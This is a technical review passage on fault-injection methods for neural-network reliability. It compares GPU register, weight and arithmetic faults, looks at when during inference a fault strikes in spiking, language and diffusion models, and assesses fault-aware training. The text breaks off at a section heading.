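In *Evaluating the impact of Permanent Faults in a GPU* (Guerrero-Balaguera, Galasso and colleagues, 2022), the Turin group directly compared register faults with weight faults in four image classifiers (LeNet, AlexNet, Darknet19 and VGG-16). For each classifier, they injected about 16,500 faults into the ten most used registers and between 62,435 and 306,750 into the weights. They counted a fault as critical if it caused at least one image to be misclassified. Excluding crashes, up to 64% of register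 faults were critical, compared with at most 7% of weight faults. They concluded that application-level campaigns give overly optimistic results. *Effective fault simulation of GPU's permanent faults for reliability estimation of CNNs* (Guerrero-Balaguera, Sierra and Reorda, 2022) reached the same conclusion for faults in arithmetic units.

The gap between 64% and 7% exaggerates the difference because the 64% excludes faults that crashed the program. Up to 60% of the register faults did so, and at that rate the critical faults would be only about 26% of the total. The critical share was also lower when the researchers tested all the registers that one thread used, at no more than 10% in three of the networks and almost 20% in AlexNet. These figures are much closer to the 7% for weights, but a further 32% to 45% of the faults hung the GPU. The strongest evidence against injecting faults only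 into weights is therefore that such campaigns miss these crashes and hangs.

Register faults also did harm at more bit positions. In AlexNet, stuck-at-1 faults reduced accuracy by up to 68% on average, mainly in bits 25 to 30, while stuck-at-0 faults never reduced it by more than 9%. Bit 30 is the top exponent bit, which had the largest effect in the weight experiments as well.

### From logic gates to a misread digit

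Forcing one bit of a register is still a simplification for faults inside an arithmetic unit. A broken gate deep inside a multiplier may affect the result for some inputs only, and the wrong bits can change from one input to the next. Rodriguez Condia, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-level Approach to Evaluate the Impact of GPU Permanent Faults*, captured this by simulating the unit gate by gate and replaying its errors on a real GPU. Their method has four steps:

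1. Run LeNet on the GPU and record the inputs of every instruction that uses the floating-point or integer unit. These made up 65.9% of its 17.5 million instructions.
2. Feed the recorded inputs to a gate-level model of each unit with one stuck-at fault in it, and compare the outputs with the correct ones. The two units together had 22,044 possible faults.
3. Store the differences in a table for each fault. While LeNet runs on the real GPU, look up each instruction's inputs in the table and apply the matching error to its result.
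4. Compare the prediction with the golden run.

Many faults never reached a unit's output. In the floating-point unit, only 9.84% of faults reached the output for additions, and 18.72% for instructions that multiply and add in one step. About 90% of wrong floating-point results had only one wrong bit, which supports the common single-bit fault model. But the number of different errors per fault ranged from one to more than 900,000, so a tool that flips the same bit every time would often misrepresent the fault.

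Integer faults were again the most disruptive, with 81.8% to 97.5% stopping the program. Most floating-point faults had no effect or only shifted the scores, but up to 15.5% changed the prediction, with the highest rate for combined multiply-add instructions. These percentages appear to cover only faults that reached the unit's output. If so, the 15.5% corresponds to about 2.9% of all faults in the floating-point unit, because only 18.72% of them reached its output (0.155 × 0.1872).

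The result also depended on which copy of the unit was faulty. Faults in cores of the most used of the 38 multiprocessors did more harm than faults in cores of the least used. The GPU's scheduler determines where each thread runs, and this varies from run to run.

The gate-level step took up to 1,180 hours and the replay up to 207, while simulating the whole GPU would take an estimated 10,000 days or more. One weakness of the faster method is that its gate-level model comes from an open-source design that is simpler than modern GPUs. Another is that an early error can give a later instruction an input that never occurred in the recording, and the tool then skips the error because the table has no entry for that input.

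Faults in a GPU's scheduling and control circuits need this kind of method even more, because they have no suitable software fault model. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes how a fault in a shared resource such as the scheduler can affect all 32 threads of a warp, the group that executes each instruction together. In *Understanding the Effects of Permanent Faults in GPU's Parallelism Management* (2023), Guerrero-Balaguera, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues injected 583,000 faults into gate-level models of these circuits. They then reproduced the resulting errors in 15 programs, including LeNet and YOLOv3, and 45% led to silent data corruption.

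### Which protection looks best?

Engineers often use fault injection to choose between ways of protecting a network, and the level at which faults are injected can change which one they choose. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions* (Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues, 2024) tested LeNet5, MobileNetV2 and ResNet18, each without protection and with three methods that limit the size of neuron outputs. Ranger cuts off values outside the normal range, Swap ReLU6 replaces the neurons' usual function with one that never exceeds 6, and Adaptive Clipper combines limits with fine-tuning of the weights.

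The instruction-level campaigns injected 10,496 stuck-at faults into registers and 1,536 into the inputs and outputs of arithmetic units, all for one thread on one multiprocessor. They took about 96 hours on a workstation. The application-level campaigns flipped single bits in a random sample of weights large enough for a 0.5% margin of error at 95% confidence. They took about three hours, but on a six-node cluster.

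The weight faults never caused a crash, while up to 47.5% of register faults did so in MobileNetV2. No more than 10% of weight faults were critical, compared with up to 31% of instruction-level faults. The best protection for MobileNetV2 also changed. Against weight faults it was Swap ReLU6, which reduced critical faults by 0.4 percentage points. Against register and arithmetic faults it was Adaptive Clipper, which reduced them by up to 29.43 points. (The paper's conclusion has the two methods the other way round, which contradicts its results section.)

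A stuck bit acts many times during one inference, so comparing it with a single flipped weight may seem unfair. The researchers therefore made a second comparison. They counted how often the stuck bit actually changed a value, divided this by the number of times the program used the register, and treated the result as a bit error rate. Then they injected random flips into weights or neuron outputs at rates in the same range. For rates between one and ten per million, ResNet18's accuracy was:

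| Protection | No faults | Flips in weights | Flips in neuron outputs | Stuck-at fault in an arithmetic unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.14% | 30.66% | 73.99% | 67.27% |
| Adaptive Clipper | 84.13% | 41.26% | 75.96% | 50.35% |
| Swap ReLU6 | 72.80% | 30.64% | 70.97% | 71.70% |
| Ranger | 88.14% | 43.92% | 80.37% | 42.53% |

Ranger gives the highest accuracy in both application-level columns and the lowest with a faulty arithmetic unit, where it is 24.74 points worse than no protection. Swap ReLU6 goes from last to first, although it lowers accuracy by more than 15 points when there is no fault. This may be because matching the rates equalises only the number of wrong bits. The random flips are scattered over the network, while a stuck bit always affects the same position in the same unit.

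The ranking doesn't change in every network, although Esposito and colleagues describe the change as complete. In LeNet5, weight flips and arithmetic faults at the same error rates put the options in the same order: Adaptive Clipper, Ranger, Swap ReLU6 and no protection. MobileNetV2's accuracies are harder to interpret because two of the fault-free values differ between the two halves of the published table. The ResNet18 result is the clearest evidence that the level of injection can reverse a ranking, but it comes from one thread on one GPU.

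### A transient fault in a systolic array

For transient faults, software injection can err in the opposite direction. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs most of the network in PyTorch and simulates only the affected part of a layer at the register-transfer level. The tool sends one tile of inputs and one of weights to a simulated systolic array, flips a bit there during the calculation and returns the faulty result to PyTorch. It does not simulate the rest of the chip, such as the processor and the memory.

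In the tested arrangement, each element of the array keeps the running sum of one output while weights and inputs pass through, so a transient fault can affect several outputs. A weight corrupted near the left edge travels along the row and enters more calculations than one corrupted near the right edge. A fault in one of the control signals makes an element take the sum from the element above for one cycle. The faulty signal then passes down the column and does the same to every element below, so faults in the upper rows are the most harmful.

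On the first convolutional layer of ResNet-50, the tool was on average 569 times faster than simulating the full chip. For an 8 × 8 array, the time fell from 1 hour 16 minutes to 5.86 seconds. Whole campaigns on ten networks took on average only 6% longer with the tool than with fault injection purely in software.

Tonetto and colleagues checked their tool's accuracy by injecting the same faults with HDFIT, an established tool that adds injection code to the hardware description. The two tools gave identical outputs, which confirms that the faster injection method works. But HDFIT also simulated only the array here, so the test doesn't compare the results with those of a full chip. Their tool doesn't cover faults outside the array, including many that could make the chip hang.

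The ten campaigns included nearly 42 million faults. On average, 0.55% of the faults in the simulated array changed the top prediction, compared with 2.98% of the faults injected in software. The software figure is higher because it leaves out masking in the hardware, as when the array multiplies a wrong weight by zero during its short time in a register. The size of the gap also varied between networks:

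| Network | Critical faults, software injection | Critical faults, simulated array |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 9.95% | 0.91% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.97% | 0.61% |

DeiT-T, a small vision transformer, looks almost four times as vulnerable as MobileNetV2 in software but is slightly less vulnerable in the simulated array. Multiplying all the software results by a fixed correction factor would therefore not reproduce the array results.

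These results don't contradict those from Turin. The Turin experiments used permanent faults, which act repeatedly and can also corrupt memory addresses, while the faults in the array lasted one cycle and affected only the calculation. Together, the results show that an engineer can't assume application-level figures are always too high or always too low.

### When application-level injection is enough

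Application-level injection is most accurate for faults in the memory that holds the weights, because the chip loads the same wrong weight no matter which multiplier uses it. The Turin group accepts that this method can mimic permanent faults in system memory. According to the 2025 paper, GPUs also have smaller internal memories, and changing the stored weights does not represent faults in them.

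Because the method doesn't depend on the chip, researchers can use the same fault list to compare two networks before choosing the hardware. Instruction-level results are harder to transfer because the GPU's software library chooses different programs for the same layer on different chips, as the 2025 paper shows for the RTX 3060 Ti and the Jetson Nano. A ranking of protections on one GPU may therefore not hold on another, just as a ranking from weight faults may not hold for arithmetic faults.

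A compromise is to find out once how a hardware fault changes a layer's output and then inject that pattern in software. The pattern has to come from the chip that will run the network. Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues injected more than 240,000 faults into single convolutional layers, partly for this purpose. FIdelity, a tool for a different type of accelerator, also approximates hardware errors in software.

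The choice matters most when the memory already has error-correcting codes, which repair single flipped bits. These codes correct many of the weight faults that application-level injection models well, but they don't correct a wrong result from a multiplier. A campaign that injects only weight faults would then mainly test the part of the system that is already protected.

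## Does it matter at which moment of inference a fault strikes?

A chip runs a feed-forward network one layer after another, so when a transient fault strikes a computing circuit determines which layer it affects. If one layer takes half the running time, about half of randomly timed faults strike during it. Timing matters less for a flipped bit in a stored weight, because it only determines whether the damage starts with the current image or the next one.

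When a network uses the same layers many times to produce one result, the experimenter also has to choose the step at which a fault strikes. A spiking network processes a recording over many time steps, a language model writes its answer token by token, and a diffusion model refines an image over dozens of steps. An early error may spread through the later steps, or they may correct it.

### A window of clock steps in a spiking network

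SpikeFI's formula for a weight that is wrong only between times t₁ and t₂ has a counterpart for neurons. For a saturated neuron, which fires at every clock step whatever its input, the definition of Spyrou and colleagues amounts to

Ŝ(t) = 1 if t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂, and S(t) otherwise

where S(t) is 1 if the fault-free neuron fires at step t and 0 if it doesn't.

Varying the length of the fault window tests how much disturbance the network tolerates. The networks in the SpikeFI demonstrations choose the class whose output neuron fires most often. In a hypothetical fault-free sample of 300 steps, the correct neuron fires 60 times and the runner-up 10 times, both at an even pace. If the runner-up is saturated for L steps, it fires about 10 × (300 − L) / 300 + L times, which exceeds 60 once L reaches 52. If the correct neuron is dead for L steps instead, it fires about 60 × (300 − L) / 300 times, which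 falls below 10 only when L exceeds 250.

The start of the window doesn't matter in this example because the spikes are evenly spaced and the network only counts them. It could matter in a real recording of a hand gesture, where the informative movement may come early or late. The effect of a fault in a hidden neuron can also outlast the window, because the neurons it feeds add up their recent input and so carry the error forward. If the fault comes in the last few steps, the error has little time to reach the output. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could slide a window of fixed length through the sample, then fix the start and lengthen the window. Spyrou and colleagues did neither in their demonstrations, so the size of these effects in their networks is unknown.

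### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the first stage of inference, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results for each token in the key-value cache. In the second stage, called decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, reading the cache and adding to it at each step. An early error can therefore reach later tokens either by corrupting the cache or by changing a generated token, which the model then takes as input for the next one.

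In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) present LLMFI, a tool that lets the experimenter choose the stage of inference at which a fault strikes. It also separates the computation of the first output token from the rest of prefill, where it normally belongs, by running the last token of the prompt through the model again. They tested three models on 13 tasks. The models, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek's 7B chat model and Google's Gemma-7B, have 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters, date from 2023 or 2024 and are small by current standards. Nine of the tasks were sets of multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions (two of them multilingual), two were mathematics and two were programming.

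In each run, the tool flipped one bit of a 16-bit floating-point number, in either a neuron output or a weight. It chose a random place in the model and, for decode, a random step, and repeated this ten times for each question. The model always picked the highest-scoring token. Chatbots usually choose at random among the likely tokens, but that randomness could make the faulty run differ from the golden run even if the fault had no effect.

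The table shows the average drop in accuracy across the three models, in percentage points, for four of the tasks. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions, ARC science questions, GSM8K math word problems and HumanEval programming problems.

| Fault and stage | BoolQ | ARC | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fault, prefill | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 2.26 |
| Neuron fault, first token | 4.25 | 2.90 | 1.25 | 3.95 |
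| Neuron fault, decode | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Weight fault, prefill | 1.67 | 1.38 | 1.93 | 4.21 |
| Weight fault, first token | 0.59 | 0.49 | 2.20 | 5.01 |
| Weight fault, decode | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |

Decode faults cause almost no loss in BoolQ and ARC because the scored answer is in the first token, which a later fault can't change. This also explains why neuron faults do the most harm at the first token. In the mathematics and programming tasks, weight faults do more harm than neuron faults at every stage. Huang and colleagues attribute this to persistence, since a wrong weight affects every later token while a wrong neuron output affects a single pass through the model.

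One pattern doesn't fit this explanation. In all four mathematics and programming tasks, weight faults that began at the first token did slightly more harm than those that began in prefill, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. A weight that goes wrong in prefill and stays wrong should affect the first token too, so the earlier fault should be at least as harmful. The published results have no margins of error, so the difference could be due to chance.

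### Some tokens matter more than others

The decode figures for long answers are probably too low, because HumanEval allowed up to 512 output tokens and a randomly chosen step could come after a short program was already complete. Huang and colleagues therefore also injected faults at fixed steps (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) while running Phi on GSM8K and HumanEval. The model recovered less often from errors in the early steps, which tend to shape the rest of the answer.

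For one GSM8K problem, researchers injected 100 faults at every fourth step from 4 to 64. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most of these steps but fell by up to 10% at two of them, which an average over all steps would hide. The researchers suspect that tokens like the numbers in a calculation are critical, and that a word like "the" matters much less.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also found in *ReaLM* that prefill is more sensitive than decode. They injected errors into prefill only, decode only or both while LLaMA-2-7B summarised articles and solved GSM8K problems. But they set a bit error rate instead of a fixed number of faults, so the stage with more computation received more errors. In summarisation, where the prompt is much longer than the answer, that stage is prefill. Their result shows which stage is more vulnerable at a given error rate, while LLMFI measures the harm per fault.

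A model working as an agent, calling software tools and reading the results, may still complete its task after a wrong output. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, found that agents with a corrupted weight still completed the task after 3% to 26% of malformed tool calls, depending on the model. The weight was corrupted for the whole run, so the experiment doesn't show whether the moment a fault strikes matters.

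### The moment within one pass

A language model runs through a stack of similar blocks for each token it generates, so the timing of a fault within a pass again corresponds to its position in the network. With faults at the first token, Phi's accuracy on ARC was between 81.3% and 82.2% for faults in the first 29 blocks and about 80.3% for faults in the last three. The other two models showed the same late drop. Fewer blocks remain to dampen a late error, which agrees with what Salami and colleagues found for transient faults in a simulated accelerator.

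Xie and colleagues found earlier layers somewhat more vulnerable. The stage of inference may explain the disagreement, because they injected these faults during prefill, when an error in an early block can corrupt the cache entries of all later blocks. An error at the output of the last block doesn't reach the cache.

Both groups found that the down projection is the most sensitive submodule. This is the step in each block that narrows the list of values for a token after an earlier step has widened it. Faults there in the last block lowered the three models' BoolQ scores by 7 to 10 points, while the widening step was the most robust submodule. Huang and colleagues think that narrowing concentrates the error. Xie and colleagues instead point to the normalisation that follows, which rescales all the values by their average and spread, so that one huge value distorts the rest. Their explanation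 also accounts for the sensitivity they found in the attention part's output projection, which does not narrow anything.

LLMFI can also flip bits in the cache. These faults lowered ARC scores by only 0.2 to 0.8 points, but the damage varied sharply between neighbouring layers. Phi's accuracy was 82.5% with faults in layer 8's cache and 73.3% with faults in layer 9's.

Other properties of the fault and the model can matter as much as timing or more. On BoolQ, Phi's accuracy fell to 62.8% when prefill faults hit the top exponent bit but stayed above 80% for every other bit. Its average accuracy over all 13 tasks was 64.0% with one flip in a weight and 61.9% with two flips in the same weight. Weight faults in prefill lowered accuracy on ARC by 1.4 points for Phi and by 0.7 points for a larger version that uses only some of its weights for each token.

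### How often should each stage be hit?

A campaign that reports one figure for the whole run has to decide how to distribute its faults over time. The overall failure rate is

F = p₁ · f₁ + p₂ · f₂ + …

where p is the share of faults that fall in each stage and f is the failure rate of that stage. Suppose, as an invented example, that stage A does 90% of the work and 1% of the faults there cause a failure, while stage B does 10% of the work and 20% of its faults cause one.

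| Way of choosing the moment | Share of faults in A | Share in B | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over executed instructions | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9% |
| Equal number per stage | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5% |

The network is the same in both rows. The first figure estimates the chance that a randomly timed fault does harm, if every instruction is equally likely to suffer one. The second doesn't correspond to anything that happens in service, but with 1,000 faults, the equal split puts 500 in stage B instead of 100, which gives a more precise failure rate for that stage. The experimenter can then combine the two stages' rates with the correct weights.

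Drawing layers with equal chances causes the same problem. In the network that Salami and colleagues ran, the last layer does so little of the computation that such a campaign would hit it hundreds of times too often. This kind of step can be hard to spot in a sampling method. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws faults from the recorded stream of executed instructions, but its algorithm first picks a kernel (one GPU program) and then an instruction inside it. Unless the first draw favours long kernels, instructions in short ones are over-represented.

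Weighting changes the meaning of LLMFI's results considerably. Per fault, the first token is the most sensitive stage for neuron faults on BoolQ, with a loss of 4.25 points against 0.90 in prefill. But computing it involves one token, while prefill processes the whole prompt. If the prompt has 500 tokens (an assumed length), the loss weighted by work is

(500 × 0.90 + 1 × 4.25) / 501 ≈ 0.91 points

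compared with about 2.6 for a plain average of the two stages. The first token would account for less than 1% of the expected damage.

This affects a protection that Huang and colleagues propose, in which the model computes the first token twice and starts again if the two copies differ. In their test, it caught 82% of the harmful faults in prefill and at the first token, and the first token took only 3.4% longer to appear. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the cache during prefill, so both copies contained the same error. If they divided the test faults evenly between the two stages, the method would catch a smaller share in service, where nearly all of these faults would strike during prefill.

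The number of faults in stored values depends more on elapsed time than on the number of operations, because a particle can hit a register at any time while it holds data. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model reads a 1,000-token prompt in 0.2 seconds (the prefill phase) and then writes 200 tokens in 4 seconds. Prefill does about 83% of the arithmetic but takes less than 5% of the time. An experimenter would therefore assign prefill about 83% of the faults in multipliers, but less than 5% of the faults in registers that hold data throughout.

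### Diffusion models and other long computations

A diffusion model starts from random noise and runs the same network repeatedly, removing some of the noise each time. Every step does about the same amount of work, so choosing a step uniformly at random gives each one a chance of being hit roughly in proportion to its work. *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* (Coalson, Aahad and colleagues, 2026) used this design with three models that generate two-second videos. For neuron faults, the researchers flipped one random bit of one neuron output at one random step, then removed the fault after the video was complete. Each model generated 55,000 videos with an injected fault, 100 for each of 550 prompts.

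The effect of a fault did not clearly depend on the step at which it struck. The average change in 16 measures of video quality and agreement with the prompt ranged from −3.6% to +2.6%, with no trend from early to late steps. The positive values are probably due to chance, since a random fault is unlikely to improve a video systematically. Chance variation was therefore about as large as the overall harm from neuron faults (at most 2.8%) and could hide a moderate trend.

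Wen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, got a different result for two image generators, where errors in early steps did far more damage than errors in late ones. Early steps lay out the scene, and late steps refine its texture. When the researchers injected an error halfway through, the affected pixel drifted back towards its fault-free value over the following steps. They therefore save energy by running the chip at a low, error-prone voltage only in the steps that tolerate errors.

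Wen and colleagues started each faulty run from the same noise as the fault-free (golden) run and measured how far the two images differed, whereas Coalson and colleagues scored each video without comparing it to a fault-free one. If an early fault turns a red car blue and the prompt asked only for a car, the first method records a large error and the second records almost none.

The measure may not explain everything, though. *Iteration-Dependent Temporal Resilience in Diffusion Models for Approximate Computing* (2026) reports a sliding-window experiment like the one suggested above for spiking networks, but with deliberately imprecise arithmetic instead of faults. A 20-step window of imprecision did the most damage when it came at the start, even though the score, FID, compares whole sets of images rather than each image with its golden run. Disturbing the arithmetic for 20 steps is much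 harsher than flipping one bit, so timing may matter more as the disturbance grows.

In some recurrent models, which update an internal state at every step of a sequence, faults at late steps could do more damage than faults at early ones. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) describes experiments that disturb this state and track how the error changes. In the Mamba family of models, the error shrinks to some fraction of its previous size at each step. If that fraction were 0.9, about 12% of the error would remain after 20 steps. If the result depends on the final state, injecting faults only at the beginning would make such a model look safer than it is.

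## What is learned by injecting faults before training?

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the examples, whatever the state of the hardware. If a neuron is dead from the start, the algorithm may find weights that manage without it. Researchers inject faults before or during training for three purposes, and each needs its own test:

| Purpose | Faults during training | Faults in the test | Main comparison |
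|---|---|---|---|
| Learning around damage | Fixed, present from the start | The same faults | The same faults in a network trained without them |
| Repairing a trained network | Fixed, found after the original training | The same faults | The damaged network before retraining |
| Hardening a network for later use | Random, constantly changing, removed at the end | New faults | A network trained without faults |

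All three also need a fault-free network, trained for just as long, for comparison. Suppose a fault lowers a network's accuracy from 90% to 70%, and 20 epochs of retraining bring it back to 90%. If another 20 epochs would have raised the undamaged network to 93%, the fault has still left the network 3 points worse off, which comparing it only with its own accuracy before the fault would not show.

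### Learning with the faults in place

Spyrou and colleagues tested whether their spiking version of LeNet, a digit-recognition network, could learn to work despite faults. They added 10 new faults in each round and kept those from earlier rounds. Each fault had a random type and a random site, which could be any neuron or connection outside the output layer. Possible types included dead and saturated neurons, altered firing thresholds and flipped weight bits. In each round, they injected the accumulated faults into a separate copy of the network and then trained it.

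With up to 100 faults, the network reached its fault-free accuracy, though it learned more slowly as the number of faults grew. Beyond 100, the final accuracy dropped, and the drop grew with the number of faults. Spyrou and colleagues conclude that hardware used for training tolerates existing faults well, and that retraining is a workable repair if the network can go offline for a while.

The figure of 100 comes from one network and one random sequence of faults, with no reported repeats. The campaign on dead and saturated neurons took 13,036 rounds, two per neuron, so the network has about 6,500 neurons and 100 faults could affect at most 1.5% of them. Many of the faults may also have been harmless. Single dead or saturated neurons injected after training had no effect in the first two layers, and only 2% of the neurons in the third layer were critical.

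Spyrou and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the network trained without faults when the same 100 faults are injected into it, a comparison they would need to show that training compensated for the damage. If that accuracy fell to 60%, for example, the difference would be due to learning, but if it stayed near 97.8%, the faults did little damage to compensate for.

Keeping faults out of the output layer also improves the result. If an output neuron is dead, training cannot restore the network's ability to recognise its digit, because no other neuron represents that digit. If the 100 faults hit neurons chosen with equal probability from the whole network, the chance that at least one of the ten output neurons would be hit is about 14%.

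### Retraining for one damaged chip

Manufacturers test chips after production, so they can locate permanent faults before anyone uses the chip. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018) used this knowledge to make use of chips that would otherwise be discarded, in *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array*. They simulated an array of 256 × 256 processing elements, modelled on Google's TPU, with stuck-at faults in its logic gates. Four faulty elements out of 65,536 reduced the accuracy of a speech-recognition network from 74.13% to 39.69%.

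Their repair has two steps. The first is a bypass circuit, which passes the running sum around each faulty element, as if all the weights assigned to it were zero. Loading zeros into the faulty element isn't equivalent, because its broken circuits can still corrupt the sum. In a layer with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs, each element handles between 49 and 64 of the 4 million weights. The second step is to retrain the remaining weights while holding the lost ones at zero.

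For the speech network and a digit classifier, the bypass alone was enough with up to 25% of the elements faulty. At 50%, the networks also needed retraining to get close to their original accuracy. AlexNet, a larger image classifier, lost much more accuracy with the bypass alone, partly because each faulty element removed a whole channel of a filter. After retraining, it lost 8% at a fault rate of 50%. The researchers repeated each experiment with ten random placements of the faults, so these results depend less on luck than results from a single sequence would. They did not compare the retrained networks with fault-free ones trained for the same extra time, so the faults may have reduced accuracy slightly more than these results show.

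The 50% counts elements that the chip no longer uses. In the spiking experiment, by contrast, the faulty neurons stayed connected, and a saturated one kept sending pulses to its neighbours throughout training. Tolerating missing parts is probably easier than tolerating parts that produce wrong values, so comparing 50% of elements with 100 faults would be misleading. *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* (2024) points out that repairing a network by pruning and fine-tuning often reduces its capacity, especially if the network is small and needs all its weights. It also criticises existing fine-tuning methods for ignoring how the fault affects the calculations during training.

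Each chip has its own faults and so needs its own retraining. For AlexNet this took about an hour for 25 epochs, or 12 minutes for five epochs with slightly lower accuracy, which adds up to a lot of time across a production line. *eFAT* (2023) tries to reduce the total, in part by working out when to merge several chips' fault maps so that one retraining covers them all. However, each chip then also loses weights because of faults found only in other chips in the group.

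### Hardening with random faults

An experimenter who wants to harden a network can't know which fault will occur, so they vary the faults throughout training. Zahid, Gambardella and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, did this with image classifiers that had very coarse weights and neuron outputs, often only one or two bits each. In their accelerator, a single processing element computes whole output channels, so a permanent fault can, at worst, hold an entire channel at one value.

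During training, an added layer replaced random channels with one of the values the outputs can take, typically with a probability of 2.5% or 5%. During the backward pass, it also set the error signal for those channels to zero, because the values it had replaced had no influence on the result. The method worked best when only one layer of the network received faults in each epoch.

To test the networks, Zahid and colleagues held every channel at every possible value, one at a time, and recorded the lowest accuracy. They trained the ordinary and hardened networks for the same length of time.

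| Network | Fault-free accuracy, ordinary | Fault-free accuracy, hardened | Worst channel, ordinary | Worst channel, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit weights and outputs, CIFAR10 | 84.57% | 85.07% | 50.83% | 81.26% |
| 2-bit weights and outputs, CIFAR10 | 88.25% | 88.96% | 67.98% | 86.07% |
| DoReFa-Net, ImageNet | 54.16% | 54.19% | 22.80% | 49.92% |

Most channels in the first row's network had far less to gain than the 30 points shown. The 50.83% comes from the second layer with a channel stuck at 1. For every other combination of layer and stuck value in that network, accuracy never fell below 76.33%. But worst-case accuracy rose in every network tested, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

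Hardening can also reduce the amount of other protection a network needs. One common method, triplication, builds three copies of a circuit and uses the majority output. To guarantee that no single stuck channel would raise the 2-bit network's error above 13.84%, an engineer would have to triplicate 278 channels after ordinary training, but only two after hardening.

The network was tested on faults it had been trained with. Its 1-bit version has 1,920 channels that can each be stuck at either of two values, which makes 3,840 possible faults, and each one occurred many thousands of times during training. Testing on the same faults is reasonable if they include everything that can go wrong with the hardware, but it doesn't measure how the network would respond to a different kind of fault.

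### How much of the gain comes from the injected faults?

Any method that keeps a network from relying too heavily on a few parts may also make it more tolerant of faults. Zahid and colleagues therefore tried Dropout2D, a standard training technique that sets random channels to zero and was not designed for hardware faults. Four of five networks had higher worst-case accuracy under stuck channels when trained with Dropout2D than with fault-aware training. The benefit seems to come mainly from training with random channels missing, whatever value replaces them.

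A similar comparison appears in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020), which deals with chips that save energy by running at a low voltage, at the cost of flipped bits in memory. At each training step, the algorithm calculates the correction to the weights once with the correct weights and once with random bits flipped. It then applies both corrections to the correct weights. The table shows the average test error on CIFAR10 over 50 random patterns of flipped bits, with weights stored as 8-bit integers:

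| Training | No flips | 1% of bits flipped | 1.5% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.32% | 32.05% | 68.65% |
| Weights limited to ±0.1 | 4.82% | 8.93% | 12.22% |
| Weights limited to ±0.1, with flips during training | 4.90% | 7.41% | 8.65% |

With about 5.5 million weights, an error rate of 1% means some 440,000 flipped bits. About 94% of the improvement comes from limiting the size of the weights, which makes the network rely on more of them. The injected flips also help, especially at higher error rates, but a comparison with ordinary training alone would make them seem responsible for the whole improvement.

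*Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead* (Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues, 2022) combined three changes to a ResNet44 image classifier. The group replaced the usual activation function with the capped ReLU6, applied it before normalisation, and injected faults during training. These faults imitated errors the group had observed in radiation experiments and circuit simulations, where one transient fault in a GPU corrupts a block of values in a layer's output. They injected about 3.75 million such errors over 100 epochs. On CIFAR10, the share of faults that changed the prediction fell from 37.5% to 3.7%, with little loss of fault-free accuracy.

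The researchers added the changes one at a time. ReLU6 helped considerably, but injecting faults during training then added very little. Accuracy under faults rose further only when they also changed the order of the steps. They think that extreme values had distorted the averages used in normalisation, and that cutting these values off first let the network benefit from the injected faults. This is plausible, but they didn't test ReLU6 and the new order without fault injection, so the new order alone may account for most of the last improvement.

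A more recent method adds a repair step that runs whenever the network is in use. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, trained networks on six tasks that require predicting a number, such as a house price. A penalty during training forces the weights and neuron outputs into a regular pattern, so that the program can recognise a corrupted value and estimate it from its neighbours. Switching the repair off in a trained network suggests that it removes about 23% of the excess error caused by faults. The benefit over networks trained on the same faults without the penalty or the repair is only 13.7% on average, and it disappears in one task. The second comparison is fairer because the first switches off a repair that the network was trained for.

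Ma and Bloom also built an approximate version of Cavagnero and colleagues' method. Averaged over the full range of fault rates, it reduced the excess error by only about 9% compared with an unprotected network. Ma and Bloom argue that cutting off large values works better for classifiers, which only need the right class to score highest, than for networks whose answer depends on the exact size of the values. A gain measured on image classification may therefore not carry over to other tasks.

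### Do the training faults have to match the real ones?

The evidence is mixed. Zahid and colleagues also tested a fault in the connection between layers that holds one pixel at the same value in all channels. With this fault, fault-aware training beat Dropout2D in all three networks they tried. In one, the worst-case accuracy was 86.55% against 82.48%. They conclude that the injected faults should resemble those of the target hardware.

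Cavagnero and colleagues trained only on corrupted blocks but also tested on single values and lines. They also injected faults into the GPU's machine instructions, and the hardened network again did much better. When random values replaced the results of a whole group of GPU threads, hardening made wrong predictions more than ten times rarer on CIFAR10 and 3.2 times rarer on CIFAR100. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021), an extended version of the low-voltage study, reports that training on evenly scattered bit flips also protects against errors concentrated in certain parts of memory.

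Ma and Bloom deliberately used different faults in training and testing. During training, they set contiguous blocks of inputs or weights to zero or reversed the signs of weights. In the test, they flipped bursts of neighbouring bits, with single flips the most common and long bursts rare. When they trained on the test faults instead, the excess error changed by only 3.3%. This figure is for the complete method, including its repair step, so it doesn't show how much matching the training faults to the test faults matters for fault-aware training alone.

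### What hardening costs

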